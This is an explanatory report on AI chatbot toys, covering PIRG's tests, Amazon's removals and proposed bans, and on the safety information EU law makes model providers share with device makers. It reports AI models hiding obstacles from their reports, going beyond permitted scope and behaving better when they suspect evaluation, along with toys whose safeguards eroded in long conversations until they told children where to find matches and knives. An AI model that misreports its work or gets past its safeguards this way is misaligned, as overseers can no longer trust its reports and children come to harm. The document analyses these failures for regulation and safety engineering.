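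The other two toys did better. Curio's rocket refused most of the questions about dangerous objects and kept to its limits even in long conversations. Miko 3 told a supposed five-year-old where to find matches, but it remembered almost nothing from one question to the next, so a conversation had little chance to drift. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, and Miko's website mentions "GPT" for a sister product, but neither company makes clear which model its toy uses. If all three toys ran on similar models, the integrators' choices explain much of the difference. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges, so FoloToy could have known to keep conversations short, though this would have made its bear less engaging.

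When PIRG asked OpenAI why it let other companies build children's products on its models, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which made those companies responsible for keeping minors safe. It also said it offers them tools to detect harmful content and monitors activity for violations. Murray and colleagues could not determine whether toy makers have to use the tools.

### The suspension and what followed

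PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. Within about a week, OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), which is fast by the standards of product regulation. But OpenAI's model had handled PIRG's test conversations on GPT-4o, some of them up to an hour long, and OpenAI announced action only after PIRG made them public. OpenAI's monitoring may have flagged the conversations earlier without anyone outside the company hearing about it. Futurism also found that, after the suspension, Amazon still listed several other teddy bears that claimed to run on OpenAI's models, which suggests that OpenAI had acted on the toy that drew publicity but not yet on the others.

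The National (2025) reported that FoloToy changed the bear after an internal safety audit. In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have advertised a model it didn't have, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models whose weights OpenAI gives away. It could also have gained access through a cloud reseller. A parent can't tell which explanation is correct, and OpenAI declined to clarify.

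PIRG found the same kinds of failure in other companies' toys a year later. Daily Voice reports that the Alilo bunny and the GoLabs panda gave sexually explicit answers in tests for PIRG's 2026 report. The panda also explained how to light a match and gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives.

### Fifteen minutes to build a teddy bear

PIRG next tested how model providers vet developers. For its March 2026 report, it signed up for developer access at OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI and noted what each one asked. Landymore reports that four of the five asked only for basic details, such as an email address and a credit card number. The fifth, Anthropic, asked how the testers meant to use its models and whether their product was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot imitating an AI teddy bear on each of three platforms, in less than 15 minutes each time.

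OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, argues that it makes no sense for companies without a child-safe chatbot to let anyone with a credit card build a children's product on the same technology. OpenAI replied that its policies protecting minors apply to every developer and that it acts against those who break them. It also said it runs programs called classifiers to scan its services for harmful content.

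The two sides are partly talking about different stages, screening at sign-up and monitoring afterward. PIRG showed that almost nothing stops a toy maker at sign-up. Its simulated bears never went on sale or talked to a child, so the test can't show whether OpenAI's classifiers would have caught a bad one later. Kumma is better evidence on that point and reflects poorly on OpenAI, but it is one case.

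PIRG also looked for toys already on the market and found more than 20 linked to OpenAI's models, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Landymore reports at least five that claimed to use Google's Gemini, despite Google's ban on products for minors. These counts rest largely on advertising, and a seller may name a famous model without using it. Providers still have reason to investigate these claims, since any that are false misuse the provider's name and the rest may reveal customers who are breaking its rules. An easy first step for Google would be to search online shops for its own name.

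Murray and colleagues point to a case study on Google's website that further complicates the company's position, because it seems to imply that Gemini helps provide the guardrails in Miko's toys. Google may have agreed to this in a separate contract, or it may see a difference between filtering a toy's replies and writing them. Either way, a small toy maker that follows the public terms could end up competing with a company whose arrangement with Google it knows nothing about.

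Outsiders could check more of this if toy makers had to name their models. Cross thinks it is in the public interest for people to know which model they are talking to. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that PIRG also wants companies to let external researchers test toys before release. Fairplay, a group that campaigns against marketing to children, says more than 100 experts and organisations have asked toy companies to publish the answers they gave to two US senators about their safeguards. In March 2026, a group of senators asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate AI toys. The Office of Senator Duckworth (2026) complained that sellers reveal little about how they collect and use children's data.

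### How often toys fail

Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, provides the only percentage in this debate. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated 27% of the outputs from three talking toys as inappropriate for children, in categories that included self-harm, drugs and risky advice. The toys were Miko 3, Bondu and Grem, which is another Curio toy. Researchers set the accounts to ages between 6 and 13, asked prepared questions and played freely with the toys. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that when a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it suggested a roof or a window and added a reminder to be safe.

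In Common Sense Media's poll, only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported that a toy had said something inappropriate. The organisation concludes that the actual rate is much higher than parents report. It may well be, but the 4% is a share of families who noticed at least one bad reply, while the 27% is a share of replies, many of them to questions that researchers chose because they were difficult.

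A rough calculation shows how far apart the two numbers are. If 27% of replies in ordinary play were inappropriate, and each reply were independent of the last, the chance that a child would hear at least one inappropriate reply in ten would be 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%. Nearly every family with such a toy would have had one within minutes of first using it. Some parents would miss it, since children often play alone, and 33% of parents told the pollsters that they were unsure. But it's hard to believe that enough parents missed these replies to explain the gap, so the rate in ordinary play is probably far below 27%, though neither number is enough to estimate it.

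PIRG's results have the same limit. Murray and colleagues call the answers they print a sample and note that the same question can produce different replies. Their researchers also chose which toys to buy and pressed on the subjects most likely to cause trouble. That is a sensible way to find faults, and a single detailed answer about matches proves that a toy can give one. Estimating how often this happens would require a random sample of real conversations. Toy makers and model providers might hold such records, and children's privacy is a good reason for them not to share the recordings, but they could still count the failures themselves and publish the totals.

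### A toy with no maker to ask

Two British investigations in November 2026 found problems that OpenAI could not solve by changing its policy. The campaign group Alliance 4 Children tested a plush bunny sold under the name Luocute on Amazon's UK site and eBay. The bunny gave sexual replies when an adult spoke to it as a young child would. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reports that its sellers marketed it for toddlers and advertised 66 languages and an option to clone a parent's voice. The campaigners had found at least 28 chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing. The government opened an investigation, and Amazon began removing the bunny after Mortimer's newspaper, *Byline Times*, asked about it.

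The BBC tested a £75 plush toy called Doubao, sold online as My Baby Bunny for children as young as three. A reporter asked it to define the word "sexual", which it seems to have misheard. It replied that it couldn't help with killing, told her to call the emergency services and advised her to move away from anything she could use to hurt herself. When she pointed out that she hadn't mentioned self-harm, it apologised (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for three-year-olds gave unprompted self-harm reply, BBC finds*).

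In a sense the safeguard worked, because a model that detects a suicidal user should respond in roughly this way. The fault was probably in the speech recognition, which runs before the model and which the integrator normally chooses. A model provider that tested only typed questions would miss this fault. PIRG had found a milder case in 2025, when Miko 3 misheard its own name as "CS GO", the title of a violent video game, and began telling a supposed five-year-old about the game.

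The BBC wanted to ask the manufacturer about the failure but couldn't find it. Stan reports that the BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and companies it thought might be responsible. Doubao is also the name of a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, but a shared name doesn't establish who made the toy or which model it ran on. With no known integrator, a provider doesn't know whose account to close, and a regulator doesn't know which company to order to recall the toy. The seller is the only company that can be reached. The later section on EU product liability covers whether the seller must also pay for an injury.

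### Retailers and legislators step in

Walmart and Macy's tightened their rules on AI toys in mid-November 2026, about two weeks before Amazon (EconoTimes, *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations*, 2026). On 23 November, more than 150 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling children's chatbot toys. Amazon announced on 2 December that it was removing AI toys from unapproved brands (Constantin, *Amazon removes AI toys from unapproved brands after safety tests*, 2026). Brands must now get approval in advance and meet extra safety and privacy requirements.

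Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, notes that Amazon's removals included dozens of toys that PIRG and NBC News had identified in their tests, but that eBay had not followed by then. Fairplay's list of affected brands, reproduced in Giella (2026), *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, includes Curio and Miko as well as GoLabs and Alilo, whose toys had just failed PIRG's tests. Curio's rocket had been among the more cautious toys in PIRG's 2025 tests, and its Grem toy referred the BBC to adults when asked sensitive questions. Common Sense Media was much harsher on both Curio and Miko, so Amazon may have had good reasons to remove their toys. But a toy maker that wants to return needs to know what test result would satisfy Amazon, and Fairplay's Rachel Franz told Giella that it was unclear how the approvals would work.

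It is also hard for any approval test to prove that a toy is safe. If a laboratory asks a toy 300 ordinary questions and gets no bad answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. At that rate, a child who hears 50 replies a day would get a bad one every two days on average. Thousands of automated questions would narrow the range if they resembled what children ask, but the toy maker would have to repeat them whenever the model changed.

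Legislators have begun to consider bans. A California law will soon prohibit sales of AI chatbot toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*. *AI toys are facing trouble this holiday season* (Coleman, 2026) describes governors and retailers cracking down on AI plush toys and robots. The advocacy group Public Citizen has drafted a model bill for other states that would prohibit all AI toys (*AI is not a Toy*). Campaigners renewed their call for state bans in December, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

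In the UK, a group of MPs and peers asked ministers and retailers on 3 November to take AI toys off sale until independent tests show they are safe. The group also wants a ban on chatbot toys for under-16s. Stan reports that the government has so far collected evidence on how toy safety rules should treat AI, in a consultation that closed on 6 October. New EU toy rules instead require manufacturers to assess the mental health risks of connected toys.

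### Which check would have stopped the bear

A ban doesn't depend on knowing how often toys fail, which is an advantage while nobody knows. It also doesn't require anyone to trace the model or the maker, because an inspector can go to the shop. But it removes carefully made toys along with carelessly made ones. Common Sense Media rates the whole category as an unacceptable risk, but grants that some toys engage children's curiosity. It advises against the toys for children five and under, but only urges caution for ages 6 to 12. A temporary ban like California's seems easier to defend than a permanent one, provided somebody uses the four years to develop a test.

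Bans and retailers' rules are both weak in how they define a children's toy. Common Sense Media found cuddly, colourful toys labelled for ages 13 and over whose advertising showed children between three and eight. Amazon still sells AI companions marketed to adults, according to Fairplay, so a seller could try relabelling a toy without changing it. A retailer's rules also apply only to its own store. When PIRG bought its 2025 Kumma bear, FoloToy was selling the toy from its own website and shipping it from China, so Amazon's new rules would not have covered the sale.

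Vetting by model providers could reach those direct sales, because the bear needs a model wherever its owner bought it. Providers would need to vet only the toy makers, which avoids the usual objection that no company can review every application developers build on its models. Murray and colleagues cite a figure of over 1,500 AI toy companies in China, and a company of OpenAI's size could manage that many reviews even if every one of them applied to it. Cross suggests, more modestly, that a provider should at least have a list of everyone who has said they want to make a product for children.

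Anthropic's sign-up question could produce such a list. A dishonest developer can answer no, but the lie would give Anthropic a clear reason to close the account, and developers who answer yes would get closer attention from the start. A provider could also check the answers against the standing instructions that a toy sends with each request, since these often assign the model the role of a teddy bear. To keep a suspended developer from returning, the provider would need to verify the business behind the account, because an email address and a credit card are easy to replace.

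Vetting by model providers still fails when a device maker runs downloaded weights, or when one provider asks questions and its competitor doesn't. FoloToy already offered its customers a choice of models. Checks by retailers and providers therefore work better together than alone, because providers can catch toys that aren't sold through large stores, and stores can catch toys whose provider never asked what the maker was building. If Amazon required each brand to name its model and show the provider's permission, the provider would also learn about device makers that had hidden what they were making.

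Four of the five companies asked PIRG nothing of substance about its product, so the maker of the warehouse robot could presumably have opened the same accounts without saying it was building a robot. The robot is not sold through a marketplace, but its buyer is a logistics company that can send its own engineers to watch it work and ask for test results before paying, which few parents can do with a teddy bear. The engineers will also want to know how the planning model behaves when it fails, and the integrator can tell them only if the model provider has shared that information.

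## Getting the safety information an integrator needs from the model provider

The integrator needs to know how the robot's planner fails before its customer's engineers ask, because its own risk assessment depends on it. The integrator has to list what could go wrong, estimate how often and how badly, and decide what to do about each hazard. For a robot that runs on someone else's model, it needs six pieces of information:

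- known failure modes, such as a planner that mixes up stacked totes or reports unfinished jobs as finished;
- error rates on the device's own task, here fetching totes in a busy aisle;
- how much the response time varies;
- what the model does with unfamiliar input, such as a ladder across the aisle;
- which exact version of the model is running;
- notice before that version changes.

Average response times can hide the slow replies that cause problems. If the robot does forty jobs an hour and calls the planner five times per job, it makes 1,600 calls in an eight-hour shift. A long delay that affects only one call in a thousand will then occur once or twice a shift on average, possibly while the robot is holding a tote.

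The bear's maker needs the same kinds of information about different situations: how the model's replies change after an hour of conversation, and how the model responds to a sentence that the speech recognition got wrong.

### What EU law makes the model provider hand over

Under Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must write documentation for companies that build on the model, and keep it up to date. *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* covers companies that "intend to integrate" the model, so a robot maker can ask for this documentation before it has bought anything. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that these companies need to understand the model to build it into products and meet their own legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the information should let them understand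 the model's limitations as well as its capabilities.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents the Act requires. It begins with a general description of the model, including its intended tasks, the kinds of AI system it can go into, its usage policy, release date, licence, architecture and number of parameters. This description also covers how the model interacts with outside hardware or software, which a robot maker will want to read closely. The rest of the list covers the tools needed for integration, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type, origin and preparation of the training, testing and validation data.

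The information listed in Annex XII is enough to connect a model to a robot, but not to judge whether the robot will be safe. The list doesn't include failure modes, error rates or response time. Article 53(1)(a) requires the model provider to keep the results of its own evaluations in a separate file. The provider must give this file to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request, but the company building the robot has no express right to see the results.

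An integrator can still argue for more information, because Annex XII is a minimum and an integrator probably can't understand a planner's limitations without knowing how often it is wrong.

### The Model Documentation Form

The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help model providers comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as voluntary. Its transparency chapter includes a *Model Documentation Form*, with boxes beside each item showing whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", which here means integrators. Model providers should give integrators the items marked for them without waiting for a request. The authorities get theirs only after the AI Office asks, and only if they strictly need them.

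| Subject | Integrators receive | Only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider's name, model and version names, release dates, any earlier model it derives from | Proof of authenticity, such as a digital fingerprint of the files |
| Properties | Architecture, inputs and outputs with maximum sizes, a size range in parameters | Design specifications and the assumptions behind them; the exact parameter count (AI Office only) |
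| Access | Ways to obtain the model, type of licence, extras such as evaluation code | Channels already used in the EU and the level of access each gives |
| Use | Usage policy, intended or restricted uses, suitable or unsuitable kinds of system, required hardware and software | Nothing further |
| Training process | Nothing | Main steps, design choices and reasons |
| Data | Type, broad source, methods of cleaning and preparation | How the provider selected it, its amount, its subject and geography, checks for bias and unsuitable sources |
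| Computing | Nothing | Training time, energy, and the computation needed to train and run the model |

Some of the items that go only to authorities would be useful to a robot maker. A fingerprint of the model files would let it check that the weights on each robot are the ones it tested. The subject and geography of the training data would help it judge whether the data covered many warehouses. An integrator learns only general facts, such as that the data included images and video from the web, which is true of many models.

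The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) also requires companies that sign it to publish a contact through which integrators can request more information. The companies then have 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances, to supply what an integrator needs to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations or to comply with the AI Act. They must also update the documentation when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release. Someone investigating an accident with a six-year-old robot could need those old versions.

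Trade secrecy limits all of this. Both Article 53 and the code protect intellectual property and confidential business information, but neither lists what a model provider may withhold. The case for withholding weights, source code and details of training methods is fairly clear. It is weaker for error rates, at least for a hosted model, because any paying customer can measure them. A list of known ways to trick the planner with text on a label falls somewhere in between, since it would help an attacker as much as an integrator. Anyone who receives information from the form must keep it confidential and secure, so the robot maker can't simply forward it to the logistics company.

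### Models and companies that the duty misses

The documentation duty does not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence that meet the Act's conditions, unless they are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations. An integrator that builds a planner on Muse Glimmer, Meta's Apache-licensed model, would probably have no right to Annex XII information. The separate duty to cooperate under Article 25, covered in the next section, does not exempt open-source general-purpose models.

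The model that produces the robot's movements may also fall outside Article 53, which applies to general-purpose models. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that such a model must show significant generality and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Google's planning model probably qualifies, but a small on-board model that moves the arm may not if it only turns commands such as "grasp" into joint angles.

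Fine-tuning can also leave gaps in the information an integrator receives. According to CMS, the European Commission's guidance says that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this means using more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Google DeepMind's on-board model can be adapted to a new robot with about 200 examples, which takes far less computation than that. A fine-tuner who supplies the adapted model therefore owes the integrator no documentation under Article 53, and the original provider's documents describe the model only as it was before fine-tuning. The integrator has to get the missing information through its contract.

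### What system cards add

In their system cards, large AI companies publish much more about how their models fail than Annex XII requires. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) is more than seventy pages long and covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, false statements, obedience to restrictions and deception of users. It also includes outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception.

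This card will be more useful to the bear's maker than to the robot's maker. It has a section on replies to users under 18 and another on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, which is roughly how Kumma's safeguards failed. But the under-18 category covers both three-year-olds and 17-year-olds, and a cheap toy may run on a smaller model than the one the card describes.

The first nine chapters have no heading about machines or physical injury, so the robot's integrator has to look for tests that resemble its problem. One such test, in a chapter on deceiving users, measures how the model behaves when its search tool is broken. A planner is in a similar position when its navigation software returns an error.

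OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, offers another possible parallel. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond their permitted scope. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A robot maker would want to know whether the same restraint would stop a planner from pushing through a barrier to reach a tote. The result is encouraging, but these were software tasks, and a model that respects the limits of a computer system may still fail to recognise yellow tape on a floor as a boundary.

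The post also gives results for simulations of everyday computer work. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes over each task and scored 72.6%, while the older model took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. An integrator can't use these typical durations for long office jobs to determine how long the slowest one in a thousand planning calls will take.

Google's robot documentation is closer to the task. The video tests that Hansen and Xu reported measure skills a warehouse planner uses, but they are still tests of perception. A physical safety benchmark for this robot would have to show the planner hazardous scenes, such as a shelf with an overhanging tote or a worker kneeling behind a trolley. It would have to count dangerous plans separately from clumsy ones, because a planner can raise its overall score by dropping fewer soft parcels while remaining just as likely to put a heavy tote above someone's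 head. It would also have to count needless refusals, since a planner that refuses every job would otherwise get a perfect score.

### A gap analysis for the warehouse robot

In the law journal SCRIPTed, Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, recommends official guidance on how to compare the information in Annex XII with what an integrator's risk assessment needs. Such a comparison for the warehouse robot might look like this:

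| The integrator needs | Annex XII and the form | Examples of what companies publish | How to fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | No item | OpenAI reports that its newest models more often omit obstacles; Google puts mobile robots outside its on-board model's tested scope | Ask what has gone wrong on other customers' devices |
| Error rates on its task | No item | Google's video scores; OpenAI's computer-work scores | Measure them in the warehouse |
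| Response-time variation | No item | NVIDIA lists processing times on several chips; OpenAI gives a rough time per task | Record the slowest replies for weeks, and make the robot safe during any delay |
| Behaviour on unfamiliar input | Type and source of data, but not its subject | Google states that it hasn't tested every make of robot | Stage unusual scenes; ask about the subject of the data |
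| Version identity | Model and version names | Names for use in software, such as gpt-6.2-astra | Store the version name with every plan |
| Notice of changes | Updated documents, but no advance warning | New system cards at release | Agree a notice period in the contract |

The form does best on version identity, although a name identifies a model less reliably than a fingerprint does. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, lists the names that developers use to call OpenAI's two newest models and compares the price of the smaller one, GPT-6.2 Sol, with the prices of 6.1 Sol and 6 Sol. An integrator that wrote only "GPT-6" in its technical file would not know afterwards which of these models it had tested.

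Teichmann is more optimistic about the law than this table suggests. He writes that the Act's standardised documentation ensures that integrators receive the information they need, and that Article 53 makes model providers document "foreseeable unintended outcomes", though Annex XII contains no such item. But he also warns that the system depends heavily on the quality of what the model provider writes, and he wants a standard format with a section on limitations and known failure modes. The final code of practice, which his article discusses as a 2024 draft, includes a standard form but no such section.

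### The obstacle that the planner doesn't mention

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers this in a chapter called "Blocker Deception".

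Suppose the robot maker has OpenAI's permission to use GPT-6 Astra as its planner and is thinking of moving to GPT-6.2 Astra. The robot tries to store a 15-kilogram tote on a shelf, but something behind the tote stops it from sliding all the way in, and the arm's software returns an error. If the planner leaves out the error and reports that it has stored the tote, nobody knows that the tote is hanging over the edge of the shelf.

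The integrator can reasonably conclude that the planner's report should never be the only record of a job. It can send error codes from the arm straight to the supervisor's screen and use a camera or shelf sensor to confirm where the tote is. Both measures are cheap and would make sense even if OpenAI's finding does not apply to robots. The finding also shows that a newer version can be worse in one respect while staying about the same in most others, which is a good reason to test it before switching.

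The integrator can't learn from this finding how often its own robot will leave something out. "More often" could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, and even an exact percentage would describe OpenAI's tests, where a model might look for a file that isn't there. A planner in a warehouse gets short error codes and camera images, and its reports may be more faithful or less faithful than those in the tests. The finding also doesn't show that the old version is safer overall, since OpenAI found that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

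OpenAI's remedy may not work in the robot either. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The robot maker can write similar instructions, such as telling the planner to list every failed function call, but it would have to test whether they work.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also notes that, according to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the published misbehaviour rates are too low, and the integrator can't tell by how much. The integrator's own trials might suffer less from this problem, because a planner given ordinary warehouse jobs has fewer clues that it is being tested.

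Such a trial need not take long. The integrator could stage 200 blocked jobs for each version and count the reports that leave out the obstacle. If the old version omitted it 4 times and the new one 12 times, the difference would be just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. At 40 jobs an hour, all 400 runs would take ten hours. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more runs, and the trial could still miss a rare but dangerous omission.

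The bear's maker should read a different part of the same card, the one on refusals. OpenAI adjusted when both models refuse high-risk requests after finding that their safeguards had become easier to bypass through conversation. Mowshowitz describes the problem as only partly fixed. A toy that behaved well on the previous version could refuse more often on the new one, or its safeguards could be easier to bypass, and the maker won't know which until it has repeated its long test conversations.

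### What a better exchange would look like

The most detailed proposal comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank in Brussels. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) goes through the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems and sets out what a supplier might have to share for each. The resulting list is much closer to the robot maker's list than Annex XII is. It includes the risks a supplier has identified, how performance varies between inputs and over time, events that could make performance worse, how the supplier tested performance, and updates and patches. Schnurr calls these categories initial proposals and treats the form in the code of practice as only a starting point.

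On this account, suppliers should at least provide whatever an AI Act provider needs for compliance and can't reasonably find out alone. This helps sort the robot maker's requests. The model provider can fairly tell the robot maker to measure error rates in its own aisles, but the robot maker can't discover on its own that a planner dropped totes in another company's warehouse last month, or that a new version is coming in March.

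Schnurr distinguishes between information that the supplier sends unprompted, such as new risks and updates, and information that the integrator requests, such as details about a particular site or accident. The supplier has to volunteer the first kind because an integrator can't ask about something it has never heard of. Integrators should also report accidents to the model provider so that it can warn the makers of other devices. Teichmann likewise wants contracts that oblige model providers to pass on newly discovered risks, which he compares to a product recall. He also suggests that providers of the most powerful models keep track of significant products that use them. OpenAI would have had trouble doing this in 2025 for the toys that ran on its models.

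The Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, but when a device calls a hosted model, the integrator typically cannot see the model provider's logs. After an accident, the robot maker would have the planner's answer but might not know why it arrived eleven seconds late. Schnurr suggests that suppliers disclose whether these logs exist and share the relevant parts when an integrator suspects a risk.

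The paper proposes that a trusted third party check very sensitive material and report the result. A laboratory could try the model provider's list of known attacks on the robot's planner and tell the integrator which ones worked, without handing over the list. The Act currently gives no separate legal basis for this, so the companies would have to arrange it by contract.

Other proposals would narrow what suppliers owe. A supplier could decline requests that have no link to a specific legal requirement, and the more it influenced the risk, the more an integrator could legitimately ask. That seems sensible, and it favours the robot maker, since the planner influences nearly everything the robot does. The proposal that a supplier could avoid the duty by stating clearly that its product is not for high-risk systems is more doubtful. Schnurr would not accept such a statement from a supplier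 whose marketing or conduct showed that it knew of and accepted that use, so a company that sells a model for robots could not easily rely on one. Apple and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to. They bear no responsibility for its contents, but large suppliers would benefit from these limits.

### Help for the integrator, or cover for the model provider

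Teichmann supports disclosure because model providers have the researchers and computers to search for faults across thousands of situations, which a robot maker with twenty engineers could never do. Once providers have found a fault, they can tell others with little effort. For example, OpenAI's report on omitted obstacles is a short passage that was not written for robot makers, but it is enough to justify sending error codes directly to a supervisor.

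Critics of this approach can point out that warnings also take little effort to write. A model provider that tells customers its model may make mistakes and is unsuitable for safety-critical work has covered almost every possible accident in one sentence. The integrator can't act on that warning but still has the legal duty to make the robot safe. If someone gets hurt, the provider can reply that it had warned the integrator, a defence that the section on US tort law examines. Google's instruction that safe use is "your responsibility" comes close to such a blanket warning. The Model Documentation Form also makes such warnings easy to give, because a provider may fill in the box on intended uses by listing only the uses it restricts.

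A model provider's safety warning is useful if an engineer would do something differently after reading it. "Performance may vary in unfamiliar environments" doesn't help, because every engineer already assumes it. If a provider reported that its planner missed one in twelve overhanging totes in dim light, to take an invented figure, the robot maker could add lamps or a sensor, or keep the robot away from high shelves. Such a warning moves some responsibility to the integrator, and should, because the integrator can now prevent the accident.

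By that test, the critics' case is stronger against the EU form than against system cards. The form includes plenty of information about permitted uses but none about performance. System cards contain real findings, although a small manufacturer may struggle to find the few relevant pages among more than seventy.

The robot maker can help itself by asking narrow questions in writing, such as how often the planner has reported a failed grasp as a success and how many trials that figure is based on. A model provider that has signed the code of practice has 14 days to answer. A refusal is also useful, because the robot maker then knows to run the trial itself, or to keep the robot below the high shelves until it has.

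## Working out who holds the duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act may require a model provider to answer a toy maker's ten questions about failure modes, depending on what the AI does in the product and which company is the AI Act provider, the party with the main duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote several of the relevant articles and has been in force since 27 July 2026.

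An integrator can work through the amended Act in this order:

1. Is the AI high-risk? For a device, this usually means asking whether the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, or is such a product itself, and whether the product needs assessment by an outside body.
2. If so, which company is the AI Act provider?
3. What do the companies further up the chain still owe that provider?

### What counts as a safety component

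Annex I of the Act lists EU product safety laws, including those on toys, lifts, gas appliances and medical devices. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo third-party assessment.

Under Article 3(14), AI can qualify as a safety component in two ways. One is to perform a safety function, which the 2026 amendment defines as having the intended purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property. Camera software that stops a robot arm when someone approaches it qualifies. The AI Act provider sets the intended purpose in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

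AI can also count as a safety component because of what happens when it fails, whatever its maker intended. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. This AI is a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide, even though efficiency isn't a safety function. AI that only chooses heating times isn't one, because the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill. The Commission counts wrong outputs, late outputs and gradual drift as failures, along with outright breakdowns.

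The amendment also added three paragraphs to Article 6. The first, Article 6(1a), excludes AI used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of things like user assistance, automation, convenience and quality control. The second, Article 6(1b), overrides that exclusion for any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. Without the override, a manufacturer might hope to exclude almost any general model, since a talking toy assists its user and a warehouse planner automates a job.

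Together, the two paragraphs change little, because AI that could hurt someone by failing is still covered, and AI that has no safety purpose and can't hurt anyone was never a safety component. They may matter in borderline cases. Article 3(14) covers danger to property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety, so an energy-saving program that could at worst flood an empty cellar may no longer be covered. Manufacturers will also point out that Article 6(1b) covers failures that "would" endanger people, whereas the Commission's draft, which predates the amendment, often uses "could". The difference may be small in practice, because the draft already requires more than a theoretical possibility.

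In the gas example, the Commission's answer depends on whether the appliance's design allows a fault in the AI to lead to carbon monoxide. If a mechanical valve cut off the gas in time whatever the AI did, the same software would presumably fall outside the definition. Designers can therefore use an independent safety controller to change a model's legal category as well as reduce the danger it poses, but only if the controller covers every serious hazard. A speed limiter on the warehouse robot wouldn't be enough, because it can't stop the robot from placing a tote badly.

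### When a product needs third-party assessment

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, AI in a toy can be high-risk even if the manufacturer is allowed to assess the toy itself. The high-risk classification applies only if the toy requires third-party assessment. Manufacturers can assess their own toys if they apply harmonised standards (official technical standards) that cover all the relevant safety requirements, so they might argue that these toys don't "require" third-party assessment. The Commission treats the condition as met when the law allows self-assessment only to manufacturers that apply the standards. It relies on a recital in the new Toy Safety Regulation, under which the manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect the classification. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026)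 warns that this broad reading covers more products than businesses may have assumed.

The wording of Article 6(1) gives the manufacturer some support, but the amendment strongly supports the Commission's reading. The new Article 43(3) lets the maker of a product with high-risk AI keep assessing the product without an outside body if the maker also applies harmonised standards or common specifications for all the Act's technical requirements. That provision would have no purpose if self-assessed products could never contain high-risk AI.

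The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of those standards has been published and that the rest are still in development. The published standard covers quality management, which isn't one of the technical requirements in question. Unless other standards or specifications arrive in time, a high-risk toy will need an outside body to assess it.

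Under Article 6(1c), a product's need for third-party assessment does not make its AI high-risk if the assessment is required only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. The bear's Wi-Fi chip alone therefore does not make its AI high-risk.

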